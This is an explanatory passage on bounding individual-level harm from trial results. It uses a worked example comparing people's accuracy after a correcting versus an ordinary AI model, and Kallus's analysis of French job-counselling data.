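Even a perfect trial can only put bounds on how many individuals lost out. Of every 100 people, 40 would be right after using the correcting assistant and 16 after using the ordinary one, but the trial can't show how many of the 16 are among the 40.

| Per 100 people | Most overlap | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Right after either assistant | 16 | 0 |
| Right only after the correcting assistant | 24 | 40 |
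| Right only after the ordinary assistant | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong after either assistant | 60 | 44 |

Both columns give the same trial results. The share who would learn only from the correcting assistant is at least *p₁ − p₂*, or 24%, and at most the smaller of *p₁* and *1 − p₂*, which is 40%. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that no tighter range is possible from *p₁* and *p₂* alone.

The true share is probably near 24%. Most of the people who were right after the ordinary assistant had received a correction from it, and most of them would presumably have learned from the other assistant's correction too. The trial can't test this assumption. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) recommends trying a range of assumptions about how closely each person's two results are related. If they were unrelated, for example, the share would be 0.40 × 0.84, or 34%.

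Information from before the trial can sometimes narrow the range. Suppose half of the 100 people were unsure of the 4% definition at screening. Of these, 38 would be right after the correcting assistant and 10 after the ordinary one, so at least 28 lose out with the ordinary assistant. Of the 50 who were sure, 2 would be right after the correcting assistant and 6 after the ordinary one, so at least 4 do better with the ordinary assistant, perhaps because the firmer correction annoyed them. The minimum who lose out rises from 24 to 28, although the overall percentages haven't changed.

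Kallus found something similar in data from a French experiment on job counselling for unemployed people. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would have slightly increased the share who found work within six months, so the change looked harmless on average. But after accounting for people's backgrounds, Kallus showed that some of them would have found work only with private counselling.
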